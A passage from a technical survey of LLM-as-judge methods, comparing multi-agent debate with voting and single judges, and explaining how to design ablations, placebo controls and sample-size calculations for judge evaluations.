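*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, November 2025) gives clearer evidence on the effect of debate rounds because it uses a much larger dataset of 11,100 chatbot responses that people had labelled for safety. Its system is closer to the proposer-critic debates of the previous section than to a panel of equals. A critic argues that the response is unsafe, a defender challenges the critic, and a separate judge decides. This table shows the system's kappa with the human labels when Qwen3-14B was the base model.

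| Rounds of debate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.722 |
| Cost relative to three rounds | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

One round produced about three quarters of the total gain. Similarly, in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic's opening produced nearly all of the gain. The later decline is small, and Lin and colleagues give no uncertainty for it. The computation required levels off because a debate stops early when the critic and the defender agree on the level of risk or start to repeat themselves.

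The gain from zero to three rounds is large, but the experiment doesn't show that the exchange of arguments caused all of it, because the debate used more than three times as much computation as the version without it. Three independent verdicts from the zero-round judge would have cost about 10% less than the three-round debate, but Lin and colleagues didn't test a vote among them. GPT-4o, a stronger judge, reached a kappa of 0.759 on its own at 2.2 times the debate's cost.

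Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MAD-Fact*, tested more of the parts separately. Their panel of three GPT-4o-mini judges decides whether individual factual claims are true. The judges play roles adapted from *ChatEval*, such as a critic or a news author, and can use a search engine. In the ablation, the researchers removed one part at a time and tested the system on two sets of labelled claims. The table shows F1 on the false claims, which are harder to classify.

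| Version of the panel | BingCheck (142 claims) | FacToolQA (233 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Same role for every judge | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| One round instead of two | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| No search engine | 0.57 | 0.48 |

Search mattered most and roles hardly mattered. As with references and critiques, what helped most was information that the judges lacked.

The judges in *MAD-Fact* speak in turn, and even in the first round, later speakers can read earlier statements and search results. Ning and colleagues call the one-round version "without debate", but comparing it with the two-round version measures the value of a second round, not of discussion as a whole. On BingCheck, the reported rates imply that the second round let the panel catch two more false claims and wrongly reject eight fewer true ones.

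A panel of three different models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku) did slightly worse on false claims than three copies of GPT-4o-mini. Ning and colleagues examined the errors and found that the mixed judges misled one another more often. In another test, panels of GPT-4o judges stopped discussing a case if they agreed in the first round. Some panels agreed on a wrong verdict in that round and had no later round in which to correct it.

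### Why voting may explain the gain

A panel that debates and then votes differs from a single judge both because it combines several votes and because its members discuss the case. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated these two effects by comparing the vote before any discussion with the vote after it. They also proved a theorem that explains why discussion might add nothing.

Their model treats a judge's opinion as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. Suppose a judge puts weight a on the right answer and a total weight of M on all answers. It gives the right answer with probability p = a/M. It then hears n answers, including its own, and adds one unit of weight to an answer each time it hears it. If c of the n answers are right, its new probability of answering correctly is

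(a + c) / (M + n).

Now suppose that the judges it hears are right with the same probability p on average. The expected number of right answers is then np, and since a = pM, the expected new probability is

(pM + np) / (M + n) = p.

So the judge's expected probability of being right is the same after the discussion as before it. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The probability may rise or fall a lot in a single debate, but these changes cancel out on average.

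For the jacket item, suppose each of five judges puts weight 3 on A and 2 on B, so each is right with probability 0.6. If all five say A in the first round, each judge's probability of being right rises to (3 + 5)/10 = 0.8. If only one says A, it falls to 0.4. The average over all possible first rounds is still 0.6.

Voting, by contrast, does help in this example. If five independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68.3% of the time. If they first discuss the item for one round, each judge is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only 66.7% of the time, because all five have heard the same first-round answers and their errors are no longer independent.

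The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that each judge counts the other judges' answers and ignores their arguments, so "20% of $80 is $16" persuades a judge no more than "B sounds friendlier". But the main reason for letting judges debate is that good arguments might persuade more than bad ones. The theorem also assumes that a judge and the judges it hears are equally likely to be right on average, which suits copies of one model better than a mixed panel. An extension covers mixed panels by tracking a combined measure of the group's beliefs. The theorem therefore shows that discussion won't improve judges on average if they count answers and ignore arguments. Experiments have to test whether real models behave this way.

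In the experiments, five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks tested arithmetic, knowledge or common sense, and one tested preference labelling. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Protocol | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote on the five first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8 | 69.3 |
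| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5 | 67.6 |

Voting scored higher than debate with a third of the calls that two rounds of debate needed. The average accuracy of the individual copies also stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. For Qwen, however, the advantage of voting came entirely from simple arithmetic, where two rounds of debate lowered accuracy from 99% to 76%. On the other six benchmarks, Qwen averaged 73.2 with voting and 73.4 with two rounds of debate. Llama still did better with voting when arithmetic was left out.

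Choi and colleagues also tried to steer debates towards right answers. When a program that knew the solutions kept each right answer from changing once a copy had given it, debate clearly beat voting, which shows that discussion does produce right answers that later get lost. Real panels have no such program, so the researchers also tested two realistic substitutes, which made the copies favour the previous round's majority. These improved Qwen's debates, but the best score, 76.3, was still just below the simple vote's.

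Of the seven tasks, HH-RLHF preference labelling is the closest to what an LLM judge does, and debate did slightly better than voting on it. After two rounds of debate, accuracy was 49.7% for Qwen and 52.3% for Llama, compared with 48.7% and 49.7% for voting. Guessing between two replies would give about 50%, so these results reveal little about how a capable judge would perform. The evidence for voting over debate is therefore much stronger for questions with known answers than for human preferences.

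### Judges that make the same mistakes

Voting works best when the judges err independently, but even judges from different companies often make the same mistakes. In PRIMEAPE, Mikhailov and colleagues compared the five judges with the highest macro-F1: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4. These judges agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.46 and with the human annotators at 0.28. When one of them was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time, well above its overall error rate of 38%.

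If the judges made errors independently at that rate, all five would be wrong on about 0.8% of comparisons (0.38⁵). In fact, the annotator rejected a unanimous verdict on 8.9% of them. In more than half of these cases, the judges preferred one answer where the annotator saw a tie. Some of these may be the annotator's mistakes.

The shared errors limit what a vote can achieve, as the next table shows.

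| Judge or panel | Macro-F1 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 49.4 | 68.8 |
| Majority of the top five | 48.9 | 68.2 |
| Majority of nine | 46.5 | 64.9 |
| Majority of all twelve | 45.7 | 63.7 |

The vote of the top five did beat the average macro-F1 of its members, which was 46.4, so voting could help a team that doesn't know which judge is best. But with a few hundred human labels, the team can find a good judge and use it alone, which cuts the number of calls by four fifths.

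Choosing judges from different families wouldn't have helped much, because pairs from the same family agreed about as much as other pairs (a kappa of 0.30 against 0.29), apart from two closely related Llama models. There is also no obvious reason for discussion to remove errors that the judges share. If all five judges see a difference where people see a tie, none of them has a reason to object.

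### One judge against four other protocols

*Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) is the most direct test of panel debate on human scores. It is separate from the similarly titled *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*. The study compared five protocols using six judge models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B) and Qwen3.5 (9B and 27B). All six are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

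The judges scored two kinds of text from 1 to 5. The first was 600 Korean essays, rated on content, organisation and expression, with the average of two trained raters as the human reference. The second was 700 news summaries from SummEval, rated on four qualities, with the average of three annotators as the reference. The five protocols were as follows:

- One judge scores the text alone.
- One strict judge scores it alone. Its prompt tells it to assume that the text has flaws.
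- In the neutral debate, two judges with the same balanced prompt exchange scores and rationales.
- In the strict-lenient debate, one judge has the strict prompt, and the other has a lenient prompt that tells it to give credit where possible.
- The hidden-score debate has the same two roles, but the judges see each other's rationales with every number removed.

Both judges in a debate were copies of the same model. They scored the text independently, then revised their scores over four more rounds. A program averaged their final scores. The tables show averages over the six judge models, starting with the essays.

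| Essays | RMSE | Spearman | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | | | 3.49 |
| One judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.35 |
| One strict judge | 0.973 | 0.499 | 2.73 |
| Neutral debate | 0.733 | 0.451 | 3.25 |
| Strict-lenient debate | 0.935 | 0.424 | 2.90 |
| Hidden-score debate | 1.040 | 0.399 | 2.77 |

| Summaries | RMSE | Spearman | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | | | 4.29 |
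| One judge | 0.682 | 0.458 | 3.94 |
| One strict judge | 0.884 | 0.447 | 3.67 |
| Neutral debate | 0.687 | 0.447 | 3.96 |
| Strict-lenient debate | 0.813 | 0.409 | 3.83 |
| Hidden-score debate | 0.994 | 0.368 | 3.67 |

A single judge had the best average on both measures in both tasks, although each debate took ten calls instead of one. On summaries, the difference in RMSE between the single judge and the neutral debate could be due to chance. The strict-lenient debate was clearly worse than the single judge on both tasks. A single call had also beaten debate in mathematics grading.

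Debates between a lenient judge and a strict one ended closer to the strict judge's score. Song and colleagues also ran the lenient judge alone, and the midpoint between its average score and the strict judge's was 3.15 for essays and 3.95 for summaries. The debates ended at 2.90 and 3.83, so the lenient judges evidently conceded more than the strict ones.

The wording of the instructions may partly explain this. In the revision rounds for essays, the prompt told the lenient judge to lower any score it had given without evidence, but told the strict judge only that it "may" raise a score that was too harsh. For summaries, the two instructions were symmetrical, and the final scores were only half as far below the midpoint.

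Compared with the single judge, the lenient prompt raised the average summary score by 0.29 and the strict prompt lowered it by 0.26. On essays, the strict prompt had the larger effect, lowering scores by 0.61 while the lenient prompt raised them by 0.23. The paper also argues that the strict prompt is far more powerful than the lenient one, because lenient scores ended up close to the human average and strict scores far below it, but those distances depend on where the single judge's scores started.

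The hidden-score debate tested whether seeing one judge's score pulls the other judge's score towards it. If it does, hiding the scores should have brought the judges' scores closer to people's. Instead, RMSE rose, and the final gap between the two judges roughly doubled on essays and tripled on summaries. A score may help a judge to interpret criticism, since "the argument needs more evidence" means something different beside a 4 than beside a 2. But the program replaced every number in a rationale, not just scores, so it may have removed dates and quantities that mattered for checking a news summary.

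Agreement within a panel was a poor guide to its accuracy. On essays, the two copies of Qwen3.5-27B ended 0.002 points apart, but their RMSE was 1.281, the worst of the six. Their average score fell from 2.76 to 2.32 during the debate, further from the human average of 3.49. The two copies of Gemma 3 4B ended 0.56 points apart, but their RMSE was 0.600, almost the same as when that model judged alone.

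Song and colleagues tried four pairings that assigned the strict and lenient roles to different models, and none beat Gemma 3 27B judging alone. Which model took which role made a large difference, however. On essays, RMSE was 0.746 with Gemma 3 27B as the strict judge and Qwen3.5-9B as the lenient one, and 1.143 with the roles reversed.

### Separating harshness from poor ranking

The next table splits each protocol's mean squared error in the essay results into the squared average offset and the variance of the error, to show how much of the error is harshness.

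| Essays | Average offset | Squared error | Part due to offset | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | −0.14 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| One strict judge | −0.75 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Neutral debate | −0.24 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Strict-lenient debate | −0.59 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Hidden-score debate | −0.72 | 1.08 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

These figures are approximate because the published RMSEs and means are averages over six judges. Squaring an average RMSE doesn't give the average squared error, and differences between the judges' offsets are counted in the remainder. When the six judges' squared errors are averaged instead, the offset still explains about 90% of the error that the strict prompt adds.

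The strict judge's remainder is no larger than the ordinary judge's, and its Spearman correlation is almost the same (0.499 against 0.504). It ranks the essays about as well but gives lower scores. Adding about three quarters of a point to every score would remove most of the extra error, and a few human labels would be enough to estimate that correction.

Discussion also made the ranking of essays less accurate. The neutral debate had no strict role and only a small extra offset, but its correlation with the human scores fell from 0.504 to 0.451, which adding a constant to the scores cannot fix. About two thirds of the drop from the single judge to the strict-lenient debate had already appeared in the neutral debate. On summaries, the neutral debate lowered the correlation by only 0.011, and the roles accounted for most of the drop. Song and colleagues conclude that the loss of alignment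 comes mainly from the unequal roles and not from interaction, which is right for RMSE but not for the ranking of essays.

Two judges, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, caused more than 90% of the neutral debate's loss on essays, which narrows this finding further.

| Judge | Spearman on essays, alone | In the neutral debate | In the strict-lenient debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.409 | 0.274 | 0.295 |
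| Gemma 3 12B | 0.554 | 0.397 | 0.444 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.532 | 0.528 | 0.492 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.516 | 0.493 | 0.315 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.477 | 0.454 | 0.473 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.534 | 0.558 | 0.527 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked the essays slightly better after a neutral debate, and its RMSE improved on both tasks. So discussion doesn't make every judge's ranking worse. Models stronger than these might lose nothing from it, though they might not gain much either.

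The prompts may also have caused the loss. The published first-round prompts describe what earns each score from 1 to 5, but the prompts for the revision rounds list only the criteria. The debating judges may therefore have given their final scores without the full rubric, which would make discussion look worse than it is. An average of the two judges' first scores would also have been a useful comparison, because it includes the extra verdicts without the discussion.

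### Why roles helped in one experiment and hurt in another

*ChatEval* called diverse roles essential, *MAD-Fact* found that they had almost no effect, and *Beyond Consensus* found that they did harm. The three papers tested different roles on different tasks, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

The personas in *ChatEval* and *MAD-Fact* give judges different things to look for. A scientist might check the data, and a member of the public might ask whether the answer is clear. *Beyond Consensus* instead uses strict and lenient roles, which tell the judge to be harsh or generous regardless of what it finds. These roles add no new perspective on the essay, and neither was designed to match the strictness of human scores.

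It also matters whether judges compare answers or score them one at a time. In *ChatEval*'s main test, judges chose the better of two answers. A judge that is equally harsh on both still makes the same choice. When a judge scores a single essay, any harshness adds directly to the error in the score. The same strict role could therefore ruin a panel's scores without changing its pairwise choices.

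The evidence for a benefit is also much weaker than the evidence for harm. *ChatEval*'s finding rests on five questions and one model from 2023, at a setting that left identical judges little to discuss. *Beyond Consensus* found harm on 1,300 texts and, for RMSE on essays, in most of the judges. But that result applies to one pair of roles, and a panel with carefully chosen areas of expertise might do better. In one test, Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5 7B personas such as a doctor and a psychologist, and on medical questions debate scored 84.2% and voting 82.4%. On school mathematics, with a similar set of personas, debate scored 89.0% and voting 93.7%.

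### What the members of a panel revise

Discussion can't help or hurt much if judges rarely change their verdicts. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) measured how often they do, in September 2026 and with newer models than the other experiments. Panels of two or three models discussed 50 survey questions on political and social issues, such as whether a university education matters more for boys than for girls. Some panels used three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, others three different GPT-5.6 models, and others a combination of Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. The study had no human reference, so it can't show whether the changes were improvements.

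A program assigned each reply a friendly, neutral or hostile tone. The model then wrote the reply, stated how far it agreed with the message it was answering, and restated its own choice among the survey's options. Depending on the panel, models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies but only 10% to 19% of hostile ones. A separate model that read the replies mostly confirmed these labels.

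The models rarely changed their choices. In two-member panels, they switched options in 4% to 5% of turns. In panels of either size, the choice at the end of the debate matched the initial one in 92% to 97% of comparisons. Mixing model families made the replies more critical but didn't make the models switch more often.

Qian then secretly instructed one member of a mixed pair to oppose the other's central conclusion. The other member's replies became much more critical, with 76% reporting leaning towards disagreement, compared with 26% in ordinary debates. But it changed its choice in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the secret instruction.

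For the two open models, Qian could also read the probabilities behind the choices. Qwen3.8-27B gave its eventual choice an average probability of 46% when it had seen only the question, and 93% once its own answer was in the prompt. Arguments from the other member barely changed this probability, so the choice was already mostly fixed when the discussion began. A rationale narrows a judge's distribution over scores in a similar way. Criticism did weaken the model's support for its earlier reasoning, usually from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" when it was asked to rate its own earlier statement after an objection.

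The judges in *Beyond Consensus* changed their scores far more readily. The two copies of Qwen3.5-9B started a full point apart on essays and almost agreed after one exchange. Several differences could explain this. Lowering a score from 4 to 3 is a smaller change than reversing an opinion, the prompts told judges to accept valid criticism, and the judges were older or smaller models, at least some of which had written reasoning switched off. A designer can't assume that a panel will behave like either group, but can check by counting how often its verdicts change between the first round and the last.

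When a model reported strong agreement with a peer's objection, it changed its choice every time in panels from a single model family and 55% of the time in mixed panels, although these cases were few. In one exchange, a model switched after its peer pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, a reading its own reasoning had missed. Qian suggests that such cases are rare because all the members start from the same prompt and similar knowledge, and recommends giving them different information or tools instead of different temperaments. The study does not test this advice, but *MAD-Fact*'s ablation is consistent with it, since removing the search engine hurt that panel far more than giving all its members the same role.

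## How to design an ablation that isolates one component

Many of the gains and losses in these experiments have more than one possible cause. A panel may beat a single judge because it casts more votes, and a critique may help because it makes the judge evaluate a second time. An ablation can separate these causes only if the versions with and without the component are otherwise identical.

### What removing one part can show

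Suppose a protocol has a rubric, a reference and a rationale, and removing the rationale lowers agreement by 3 points. The rationale added 3 points for this judge, with this rubric and reference, on these items. It might add more or less to a prompt without the rubric or reference.

Components can overlap, as the criteria and the reference did in Yamauchi and colleagues' experiment. One component can also depend on another, as when step-by-step reasoning made rubrics more useful to strong judges in *Time to REFLECT*. In the second case, removing either component loses the benefit they produce together, so adding up the two losses counts that benefit twice.

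A factorial design avoids this problem by running every combination. With two components there are four conditions: neither, each alone, and both. The interaction is the effect of one component when the other is present, minus its effect when the other is absent.

In Mikhailov and colleagues' four conditions, adding a rationale raised macro-F1 by 1.4 points in joint calls and lowered it by 1.5 in separate calls, so the interaction is −1.5 − 1.4 = −2.9 points. The average of the two effects is only −0.05, which on its own would make rationales look irrelevant. Separating the criteria lowered macro-F1 by 0.2 points without rationales and by 3.0 with them, which gives the same interaction apart from rounding (−2.8). A team that tested each change on its own would expect a gain of 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2 points from making both, but would get a loss of about 1.6.

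Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found a larger interaction between two kinds of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash was given a reference answer, the source material, both or neither when looking for errors. The table shows its balanced accuracy in each condition.

| Task | Neither | Reference | Source | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.565 | 0.552 | 0.769 | 0.618 |
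| Questions with one right answer | 0.645 | 0.919 | 0.852 | 0.903 |

On summaries, adding the reference made little difference when the judge didn't have the article, but lowered the judge's performance by 0.151 when it did. A reference summary is only one of many acceptable summaries, and the judge seems to have flagged true sentences because the reference left them out. It flagged 31% of correct sentences when it had only the article and 70% when it also had the reference. On questions with one right answer, the reference helped whether or not the judge had the source text. In *RAVEL*, a professional's text helped the judge even on open-ended writing, but that judge was ranking overall quality instead of looking for unsupported claims.

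Testing every combination of components doubles the number of conditions with each one added. Kumar and colleagues ran all 16 combinations of four factors on 166 answers: showing the question, showing the source, listing what counts as an error, and replacing the language model with a program built on an entailment model. They summarised the results with Shapley values, which average the change from adding a component over every possible order of adding the components. For a language-model judge, showing the source produced the whole gain in recall (0.322), and listing what counts as an error removed the most false accusations, 3.59 per error-free answer.

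A Shapley value depends on which other factors are in the experiment. When Kumar and colleagues included the entailment program as a factor, the source's share of the recall gain fell to 0.105. Without a source, that program labels every claim unsupported, so its recall is already perfect. With only two components, a component's Shapley value is the average of its effects with and without the other. This average is −0.05 for rationales in PRIMEAPE, and it hides the interaction completely. Papers should therefore publish the score for each combination as well as any summary.

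Interactions also take more data to detect than average effects. Suppose each of four conditions has a score with an independent standard error of s. The standard error is then s for a component's average effect and 2s for the interaction, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many items as detecting an average effect of the same size. Crossing a dozen two-option design decisions would make 4,096 conditions, which few teams can run, so it makes sense to cross only the two or three that seem likely to affect one another.

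### When a component makes verdicts easier to read

The 1.4-point gain in joint calls is an average over twelve very different judges. The three judges with the most unreadable outputs gained 7.0 points on average, so the other nine lost an average of about 0.5 points (12 × 1.4 − 3 × 7.0 = −4.2 points in total). Six of those nine did worse with rationales.

Among the three weak judges, the share of readable verdicts rose by 10.9 points. Mikhailov and colleagues counted unreadable verdicts as errors, so this increase alone would raise the score. In joint calls without rationales, only about 40% of these judges' readable verdicts were right. At that rate, the additional readable verdicts would add roughly 4 points of accuracy. The score is macro-F1, which isn't interchangeable with accuracy, but better judgment may account for some of the gain.

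The same instruction can also make outputs harder to read. Llama 3.1 70B's valid-verdict rate in joint calls fell from 97.9% to 83.5% when it had to write rationales.

Excluding unreadable verdicts doesn't remove the effect of readability. Across the twelve judges, rationales in joint calls raised accuracy by 2.4 points when unreadable verdicts counted as errors and by 2.1 when they were excluded. The second figure compares the two conditions on different sets of items, and a judge may produce unreadable output more often on some kinds of comparison than others. The small gap between the figures therefore doesn't show that readability hardly mattered. A fairer check uses only the items on which both conditions gave a readable verdict, and also reports how often each condition gave one.

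The parser that extracts the verdict can also change the result. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) defines a judge as the combination of model version, chat template, rubric, sampling settings, parser and serving system, so changing any of them creates a new judge. In PRIMEAPE's joint calls, the parser recovered 62.7% of Phi-4-mini's verdicts, but only 31.6% of all its verdicts were in the requested format. For GPT-5, the two figures were 99.9% and 99.7%. A parser that accepted only the requested format would have roughly halved the number of usable verdicts from Phi-4-mini while barely affecting GPT-5.

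### Other things that change with the component

Adding a component usually changes something else as well. Each of these side effects has a control.

| What else changes | Control |
|---|---|
| The protocol uses more calls and tokens | A vote among independent runs at the same cost |
| The prompt is longer and has a new format | A placebo, such as a critique from another item |
| The judge sees another judge's score | The same message without the score |
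| The judge has a new role | The role prompt, given to a judge that works alone |
| A different answer comes first | Every pair in both orders |
| One condition has a better-tuned prompt | Prompts for all conditions, chosen on separate items |
| The provider updates the model | Calls from all conditions, mixed together in time |

Controlling for compute matters most in tests of debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared a three-round debate among three small language models with a majority vote over nine independent answers. Debate beat a single model but not the majority vote. The transcripts alone would have suggested that debate helped, because answers changed from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong.

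In another test, debate still outperformed voting. *MADIAVE* (2025) tested how well GPT-4o could infer product attributes that sellers hadn't stated. Two copies debating for five rounds were right 87.9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a vote among ten single runs and 85.7% for one run. Voting therefore accounts for 1.0 point of debate's 2.2-point lead over a single run, and discussion accounts for at most 1.2 points.

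Two setups that make the same number of calls can use different numbers of tokens. Suppose an item takes 500 tokens, and three judges each write 200 tokens per round for three rounds, rereading the whole transcript each time. Each judge reads 500 tokens in the first round, 1,100 in the second and 1,700 in the third, so together they read 9,900. Nine independent judges would also make nine calls but read only 4,500 tokens. Results can depend on whether researchers match calls, tokens or running time, so they need to say which they matched.

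The money spent on a panel could instead pay for a better single judge. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) therefore compares its multi-role procedure with both a larger single judge and a vote of five. It cites an experiment in which every arrangement of an 8B model, including debate, did worse than one call to the 70B model of the same family.

Everything that enters the protocol before the component being tested should be the same in every condition. Elasky and colleagues generated each proposer's answer once and reused it in all their protocols. If each protocol had received new answers, debate might have done better only because its answers were easier to judge.

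A baseline prompt can include role wording unnoticed. Song and colleagues isolated the strict role by giving it to a judge that worked alone. But the prompt for their ordinary single judge also called it a "strict and consistent evaluator" for summaries, though not for essays. They argue that this probably made the single judge worse and so works against their conclusion. It still makes the two tasks harder to compare, because they differ in prompt wording as well as in content.

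Hiding a verdict from a judge is harder than hiding a score, because the judge can usually infer the verdict from the argument. When Mikhailov and colleagues deleted the verdict labels from rationales, an entailment model's inferred verdict matched the judge's 72.3% of the time, compared with 72.4% before the deletion. Showing the verdict without the reasons is a simpler way to separate the two.

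Answer order can distort an ablation when the human labels are unbalanced. In PRIMEAPE, annotators who had a preference chose A over B 58% to 64% of the time on every criterion except safety. The judges chose whichever answer came first in both orders on 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second on 4.2%. Favouring the first answer therefore inflates a judge's agreement with the annotators when A comes first. A component that removed this bias could lower measured agreement while making the judge fairer. Averaging over both orders prevents this. Reporting how often the verdict changes is also useful, because a judge can be unstable without favouring either position. Qwen3-32B had almost no average bias but kept its verdict in only 68.1% of swaps.

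Prompt choice can favour the baseline or the new component. Mikhailov and colleagues chose one of three prompts for each language by its performance in the baseline condition, joint calls without rationales, then adapted it for the other conditions. They chose it on the evaluation items, so only the baseline could benefit from a lucky result. If three prompts are equally good and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score will be too high by 0.85 points on average. The bias was probably smaller here, because the choice combined votes across all the judges. Selecting a prompt for each condition on items outside the evaluation set would have avoided this bias. It is also useful to try a second prompt, because a simpler one halved the largest coding gain in Elasky and colleagues' debates.

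### Placebos

A placebo control keeps a component's form and length but removes its useful content. Kumar and colleagues used one to test whether judges benefit from the right source document or just from having any document. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for human-marked errors in answers from RAGTruth. In the placebo condition, it received a source document of the same length that belonged to another answer from the same task.

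| What the judge received | Share of marked errors found | False accusations per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 0.607 | 12.4 |
| Another answer's source | 0.761 | 20.9 |
| The true source | 0.923 | 7.5 |

Giving the judge the wrong document increased the errors found by almost half as much as giving it the true source (0.154 versus 0.316). With the wrong document, the judge flagged more problems, and some of the extra ones happened to be real errors. Only the true source also reduced false accusations. A study that measured only recall and didn't use the wrong document as a placebo would have attributed the whole gain to the evidence.

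The placebo, a document on another subject, wasn't neutral, because such a document makes any claim look unsupported. Comparing the true source only with the placebo would therefore overstate how much the source reduces false accusations. An ablation that uses a placebo also needs a condition with nothing added.

The scoring in this experiment needed its own control. A small language model scored whether each complaint identified a marked error. On a larger sample, recall was 0.263 higher with the true source than with no source under the model's scoring, but 0.028 lower under a stricter rule based on quoted text. Kumar and colleagues tested the scoring model by pairing complaints with marked errors from other items, and it accepted only 3 of 598 pairs. It was therefore not accepting complaints at random, although no person checked its scores.

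One experiment controlled for the act of revising. A model revised its answers after reading a judge's report, and a program checked the result. The control received no report, only an instruction to revise.

| Change in share passing | Following instructions | School arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Only told to revise | +0.025 | −0.193 |
| Report from a judge without the task | −0.145 | −0.037 |
| Report from a judge with the task | +0.038 | −0.020 |

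On instruction following, about two thirds of the informed judge's apparent benefit also appeared without any report. On arithmetic, both judges' reports look harmful compared with leaving the answers alone, but helpful compared with telling the model to revise without a report. The first comparison shows whether to use the procedure at all, and the second shows what the report contributes.

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) applied the same idea to peer pressure, which matters for panel debates. Six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions, read inserted text, and answered again. The text usually repeated the wrong option the model had found most plausible. The table shows how often models abandoned a right answer, averaged over seven datasets.

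| Inserted text | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six lines asserting an option that doesn't exist | 15.2% |
| Six lines asserting the wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same claim from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same claim from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

The gap between the expert panel and the request to double-check is 69.1 points. Extra text accounts for 9.4 of these, the repeated answer for 46.8, and the expert framing for 12.9. Without the other conditions, a researcher might attribute the whole gap to deference to experts. Most of the expert framing's effect comes from the introduction, which announces a panel of expert professors. On questions where the models were less certain, the introduction added 8.8 points and the word "Expert" added 1.9.

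Hu and Qu ruled out several other explanations. Paraphrasing the six lines barely changed the rate (65.9%), so exact repetition wasn't the cause. In a test with two of the models, calling the text an unrelated random string lowered the rate from 97% to 52%, which suggests that models treat the claim as evidence unless something discredits it. Six identical lines moved these two models more than six differently named speakers did (74.7% versus 62.7%).

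A judge that changes its score after reading another judge's may therefore be reacting to the number itself, regardless of who gave it. A panel experiment can test this by showing the same verdict without attributing it to a judge. The models tested were small and had to pick from fixed options, so stronger judges may behave differently. Within the Qwen family, though, larger models were swayed more often.

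In other tests, a placebo did about as well as real content. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) studied small code models that repaired their own programs, and critiques without content beat real ones by 12 to 10. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) gave two model judges written explanations of a machine-learning system's predictions. The judges were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with a real one and 45.8% with a placebo. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the test covered only 60 cases and could easily have missed a useful effect.

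### How many items an ablation needs

Both protocols should judge the same items, because most of the variation between items then cancels out. An easy item that both protocols get right, or a hard one that both get wrong, doesn't show which protocol is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the items on which exactly one protocol is right, and checks whether one protocol is right on more of them than chance would explain.

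This also gives the sample size. Score each item +1 if only X is right, −1 if only Y is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is d, the difference in accuracy. If exactly one protocol is right on a share D of the items, the variance of the scores is D − d², which is close to D when d is small. The standard error over n items is then about √(D / n). For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, so

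n = 2.8² × D / d².

With D = 0.20 and d = 0.03, the test needs 7.84 × 0.20 / 0.0009, or about 1,700 items. Exactly one protocol would be right on about 350 of them, X on roughly 200 and the other protocol on roughly 148. If the two protocols judged separate sets of items and were right 70% and 73% of the time, each would need about 3,550 items.

On the same assumption, the 80 questions in *ChatEval* are enough to reliably detect only differences of at least about 14 points. Testing a component that changes few verdicts takes fewer items. If the protocols differ in correctness on only 5% of items, about 440 items are enough to detect the same 3-point difference.

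The formula assumes that items are independent, which often isn't true. PRIMEAPE has 2,205 pairs but only 243 instructions, or about nine pairs per instruction. A judge that misunderstands an instruction may get all nine wrong. With m items per instruction and a correlation of r between their scores, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r.

With nine pairs and r = 0.1, the factor is 1.8, and 1,700 pairs become about 3,100.

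Mikhailov and colleagues allowed for this by resampling instructions instead of pairs. They drew 243 instructions at random with replacement, took all the pairs that belonged to them, and recalculated the difference between the two protocols. They repeated this 1,000 times and used the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval. The method also works for macro-F1 and correlations, which McNemar's test can't compare. For summaries, the unit to resample is the source article.

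Testing more items can't make up for having few judges or datasets. Hu and Qu measured about 210,000 revisions, but from only 42 combinations of model and dataset. When each combination counted once, the estimated effect of the expert panel was 16.1 points, with an interval from 8.7 to 23.5.

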